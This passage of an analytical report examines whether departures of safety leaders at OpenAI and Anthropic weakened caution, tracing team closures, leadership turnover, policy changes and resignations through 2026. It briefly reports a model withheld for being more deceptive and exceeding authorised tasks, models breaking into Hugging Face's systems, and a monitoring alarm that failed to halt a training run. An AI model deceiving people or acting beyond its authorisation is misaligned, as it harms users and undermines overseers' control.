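| October 2026 | David Robinson, head of safety transparency | No successor reported | Unknown |

OpenAI refilled the post of head of safety systems each time it became vacant. That post covers the models the company is currently building, while the three teams known to have closed worked on more distant questions, such as how to control machines much more intelligent than people. This choice could reflect a hurry to release products or a belief that the long-term work belonged in other teams. Either way, nobody could regain Leike's or Brundage's influence by taking over their posts, because those posts no longer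 existed.

### The teams that closed

Safety staff had begun leaving before Sutskever and Leike did. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo resigned earlier in 2024, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information, according to Fortune (2024). Leike announced his resignation immediately after Sutskever's, following the dispute over computing power. OpenAI then closed a team of roughly 20 people. Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic three months later.

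Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he estimated nearly half of the staff who worked on long-term risks had left OpenAI by August 2024. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He also thought communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

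Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so he was describing some of this from outside. But he had refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Obsolete's *End of an Era* explains that OpenAI at the time required this promise from departing employees who wanted to keep their vested shares. Others who left before the practice became public may have had similar complaints and kept quiet.

Brundage left on better terms. He had worked at OpenAI for six years and advised its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and that he had already told the company's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. He concluded that no lab was ready, and added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. One commentator suspected that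 he had stopped giving advice because nobody was taking it. Brundage did not say so, and he encouraged other people to work at OpenAI.

Some of Brundage's work survived his departure. His teams had started OpenAI's programme of testing by outside experts and led the first several system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Robinson later oversaw these reports for 12 launches, so the practice no longer depended on the people who had started it. But someone still had to decide which models needed a report, and in April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

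The advisory work is harder to trace. Brundage helped transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, the new team under Achiam. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved that team too, so the projects had lost two teams in 16 months. Achiam told the newsletter Platformer that the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew (2026). He became the company's chief futurist and resigned in July. It isn't clear who now tells the board whether OpenAI is ready.

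In his farewell message, Brundage said that colleagues had thanked him for being willing to raise concerns. He thought they were assuming that speaking up had negative consequences and that only some people could do it. He told them that they probably overestimated the consequences and that they had an obligation to speak up. This is one of the clearest signs of champion dependence in the public record on AI labs, since his colleagues seem to have expected fewer objections without him. Whether they then raised more concerns themselves is unknown.

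Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research, resigned soon afterwards. In a farewell message quoted by Futurism, she said that after he left and the AGI Readiness team closed, she believed she could pursue the company's mission better from outside. She could not see a place at OpenAI for her kind of research. She was also unsettled by changes over the previous year and by "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". She asked those who stayed to say true things even when inconvenient, and to consider that the company's approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

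Campbell's message is good evidence that one departure can lead to another. But she lost a close colleague and a team at the same time. If OpenAI had kept the team and appointed a new head, she might have stayed.

### Three heads of preparedness

OpenAI kept the post of head of preparedness for a while, and three people held it in less than three years. The company set up the preparedness team in December 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping people make biological weapons. In July 2024 it moved the team's head, the MIT professor Mądry, to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous person's opinion, but if it is right, Candela, who took over Mądry's title, may not have had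 the same influence.

Candela left the post about eight months later to work on healthcare, and wrote that he had become an intern so he could write code again. OpenAI said it had brought all its safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. By then, only two of the five staff members on the original Safety and Security Committee still had similar jobs at OpenAI.

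In April 2025, the day after Candela announced his move, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It described the advisory group's role in more detail but did not name its members. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was happy overall to see an update, but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models deliberately trained to be better at dangerous tasks, such as some kinds of bioengineering. Such tests help show what a determined criminal could get out of a model. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous".

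OpenAI narrowed its commitments a few weeks after Candela left as head of preparedness. The company said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework. Robinson, who later resigned because he thought the company was too careless, led the drafting. Safety staff may have considered the new framework better than the old one despite the missing promise, or they may have lost an argument about it. In either case, it isn't clear that keeping Candela in his post for another month would have changed the result.

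OpenAI does not seem to have named another head of preparedness until it hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. He held the post for about five months and then moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. Mądry had held it for about seven months and Candela for about eight. None of the three had the year that even the well-regarded new risk manager in the earlier example needed to win the chief executive's confidence.

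The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web, saying that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". These accounts may describe the same arrangement. Putting the people who assess a risk next to the engineers who build the model can help, because a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on. But responsibility for a danger that combines hacking and self-improvement could now be split between two leaders, and Jain may be the only person who sees both parts.

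In early August, within weeks of this change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached the Critical threshold. If the team had been the company's main source of caution, OpenAI would probably not have slowed the work. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and the team's former members still worked there.

### From Lilian Weng to Saachi Jain

The position of head of safety systems is more stable. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded Weng in 2024 and held the position for about two years. Jain, who replaced him, had already led safety teams at OpenAI. Both therefore started with knowledge of the work and relationships with colleagues that an outsider would have had to build.

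However, Jain took over a post in a different reporting structure. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that all safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a head of research twice in less than two years. Chen told Wired that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Gizmodo mocked the turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

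Glaese had been head of alignment, so the merger put safety staff under someone with an interest in their work. They may hear about research plans earlier, when changes are easier to make. But an executive responsible for both research and safety has to settle many disagreements between the two before the chief executive hears about them.

### The dismissals and David Robinson's resignation

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information and had damaged the trust its work required. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports Achiam's response. He accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret they like, but thought OpenAI should explain what kind of information could justify such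 a drastic step. If colleagues don't know this either, some may avoid legitimate conversations with outside researchers as well as the conduct the company wanted to stop.

Robinson announced his resignation on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the dismissals. On 10 September he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency.

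According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, the departing staffer argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when something went wrong. He said this guaranteed occasional failures, which were getting larger as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He credited his colleagues' intelligence and effort, but wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was not taking enough care.

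A longer Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives more detail on the people who stayed. Robinson wrote that they were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing a nuclear meltdown. He also described an incident in which monitoring software raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, which people ended by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI now allows its teams 30 minutes to clear an alarm, though it isn't clear whether that rule was in force at the time.

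Robinson mostly described a weakness that departures did not create. He joined OpenAI around spring 2023, a year before Leike left, so if he never met anyone with nuclear safety experience, the company did not lose that expertise with the Superalignment team. Campbell believed the culture had changed as people left, while Robinson complained more that it had stayed the same as the models became more dangerous. Both could be right, since they worked in different teams at different times.

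An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company ensured its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI also said it was tightening the security of its test systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Some readers online questioned Robinson's motives and suggested that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much they made there. His shares might explain why he could afford to resign, but they don't make his account of the alarm less likely to be true.

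### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The spokesperson could point to OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to abandon the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

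By then Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Brundage, Weng and Heidecke had all left. OpenAI still decided to withhold the model, and a head of safety who had been in the post for less than three months publicly defended the decision. This is the best evidence from any AI lab that a company can make a costly safety decision with a successor in the post. It counts against the simplest version of the claim that departures weaken caution, which is that caution depends entirely on the people who left.

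It is weaker evidence against more careful versions of the claim. OpenAI still had advocates for caution after the early ones left. Robinson was either still there or had only just left, and Christiano had joined the board's safety committee on 9 September. The people who left had also helped build the tests and reporting procedures that their successors used. A lab can keep using a good test for years after its designer leaves, and not discover that nobody can design the next one until a new kind of danger appears.

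The company also had other reasons to be careful. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and Democrats in the House of Representatives had demanded answers about rogue AI agents. Another public failure would have done more damage. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought companies acted mainly under this sort of outside pressure.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model. Businesses do not want an AI agent that deceives their staff or takes unauthorised actions, so OpenAI might have withheld it for fear of losing customers. A model that obeyed its users perfectly but could help some of them make a weapon would be a harder test of the safety staff's influence, because most customers would still want it. OpenAI gave up one release but remained in the competition, releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

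### When a champion joins a competitor

Some of the caution that OpenAI lost may have moved to other labs. Leike joined Anthropic after he resigned. Schulman did too, but six months later he moved to the company Mira Murati had founded, which Weng also joined. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, had founded Anthropic. OpenAI, in turn, recruited Scandinaro from Anthropic.

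A move can leave the public better or worse off, depending on how much each lab would have listened. Suppose two labs are each about to release a dangerous model, and the public is safe only if both stop. A champion raises the first lab's chance of stopping from 50 to 70 per cent. The second lab is more careful and would stop with probability 80 per cent without the champion, or 85 per cent with the champion's help. If the labs decide independently, the chance that both stop falls when the champion moves from the first lab to the second, from

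0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

to

0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425

The champion is less useful at the second lab because other people there would have noticed most of the same problems. But if the first lab had stopped listening, so that its chance was 50 per cent even with the champion there, the move raises the overall figure from 0.40 to 0.425. Leike's account of his last months at OpenAI resembles the case in which the lab had stopped listening. He believed he had already lost the argument about the company's priorities, so the public may have lost little when he left and gained something when Anthropic hired him.

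Safety champions who move to another lab also keep only part of their standing. Leike was highly regarded among researchers when he joined Anthropic, but he still had to learn how its leaders made decisions. Researchers who move to a competitor every year or two, as several of the people discussed here have, may never stay at one lab long enough to build much influence.

### Anthropic loosens its policy with its founders in place

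A lab can weaken its commitments without losing its early safety advocates. On 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's new policy dropped the promise to pause, Dario Amodei was still chief executive and Kaplan was apparently still the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left that month. He published a resignation letter about two weeks before the new policy took effect, warning that "the world is in peril" and writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let the company's values govern its actions. He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

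His departure is very unlikely to have caused the change, because a company needs more than two weeks to rewrite a policy of this length, consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust and get the board's approval. The coming change more plausibly contributed to his departure, since drafts were probably circulating inside the company while he was deciding. But his letter did not mention the policy, and he wrote about what he had seen throughout his time there, not about one decision, so the timing may be a coincidence.

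Supporters of the new policy could also object to calling it weaker. Anthropic gave up a fixed promise but later added outside reviews, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models. The same founders therefore paused even after removing a rule that would have forced them to. The rule would still have been useful to anyone who did not trust them, because outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic followed it.

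### Did the departures weaken caution?

Caution can mean what a lab promises, how many people and teams it assigns to safety, or what it decides about a particular model. These have sometimes changed in different directions. OpenAI closed teams and dropped a testing commitment, but later withheld a model. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but later paused. The changes to promises and teams can be cited as evidence that departures weaken caution, and the later decisions as evidence that they don't.

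Departures and weaker commitments may appear together for at least four reasons. Departures may reduce caution, reduced caution may make people leave, commercial pressure may cause both, or the two may be largely unrelated.

The people who left have mostly said that caution declined before they did so. Leike resigned after a long disagreement about priorities. Kokotajlo had begun to worry before the board crisis of November 2023, and lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. Robinson resigned because he thought the company was already failing to take enough care. This fits Hirschman's argument that the people who care most about a decline have the strongest reason to leave. Their accounts agree, but they are not a random sample. People who leave for a better salary rarely write publicly about it, and people tend to remember their reasons as more principled than they were.

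There is less evidence that departures then caused further weakening. Campbell's resignation is some evidence, because she gave the loss of Brundage and other colleagues as one of her reasons. Brundage's colleagues apparently expected to find it harder to raise concerns after he left. If each departure makes the next more likely, a lab could lose much of its safety staff without anyone deciding to cut it. But nobody has identified a release that OpenAI would have delayed if Leike or Brundage had stayed. The April 2025 framework is a less convincing example of further weakening than it first appears, given who wrote it, and the Astra decision is evidence against it.

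For several posts, it hardly makes sense to ask whether the staffing or the company's priorities changed first. OpenAI's leaders moved Mądry to another job and closed Mission Alignment. If these decisions reduced caution, they changed both at once. A study that counted every change in the table as a departure would mix people who gave up on the company with people it had moved and three it had dismissed.

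Commercial pressure explains more of the record than the other possibilities do. It accounts for Anthropic's policy change, which followed no major departure and which Anthropic attributed to competition. Chen attributed OpenAI's reorganisation partly to its faster releases, and The Next Web reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". KFGO reports that one researcher resigned in February 2026 over OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could lead to users being manipulated. That week the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a plan to allow erotic content. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

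Commercial pressure is hard to rule out because it can explain almost any decision, whether a lab releases a model early for the revenue or holds it back for fear of a scandal. It would be a less plausible explanation if a lab gave up a profitable model that its customers would have liked, with no recent incident and no regulator watching. No case in the public record meets all of these conditions.

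Ordinary turnover accounts for some of the departures. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left OpenAI by August 2026, including the heads of revenue and of applications, and nobody thinks they all left because of safety. Obsolete looked up 29 OpenAI employees who had co-written papers with Brundage in 2019 and 2020, and found only five still at the company in October 2024. If people left at a steady rate over about five years, the share who stayed each year was

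(5/29)^(1/5) ≈ 0.70

so about 30 per cent left annually. At that rate, the proportion of long-term safety staff who would have left in the first eight months of 2024 is

1 − 0.70^(8/12) ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. Kokotajlo's estimate was nearly half. Even allowing for some exaggeration, ordinary turnover does not explain the exodus of 2024 well, particularly since the 30 per cent already includes people who left to found Anthropic. It is a better explanation for somebody like Heidecke, who had been at the company for about five years and did not publish a complaint.

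No evidence from AI labs is as clear as the studies of scientists who died suddenly. The nearest case is probably Candela, who moved to another team because he wanted to write code again. But OpenAI reorganised its safety governance at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of what followed was due to his absence.
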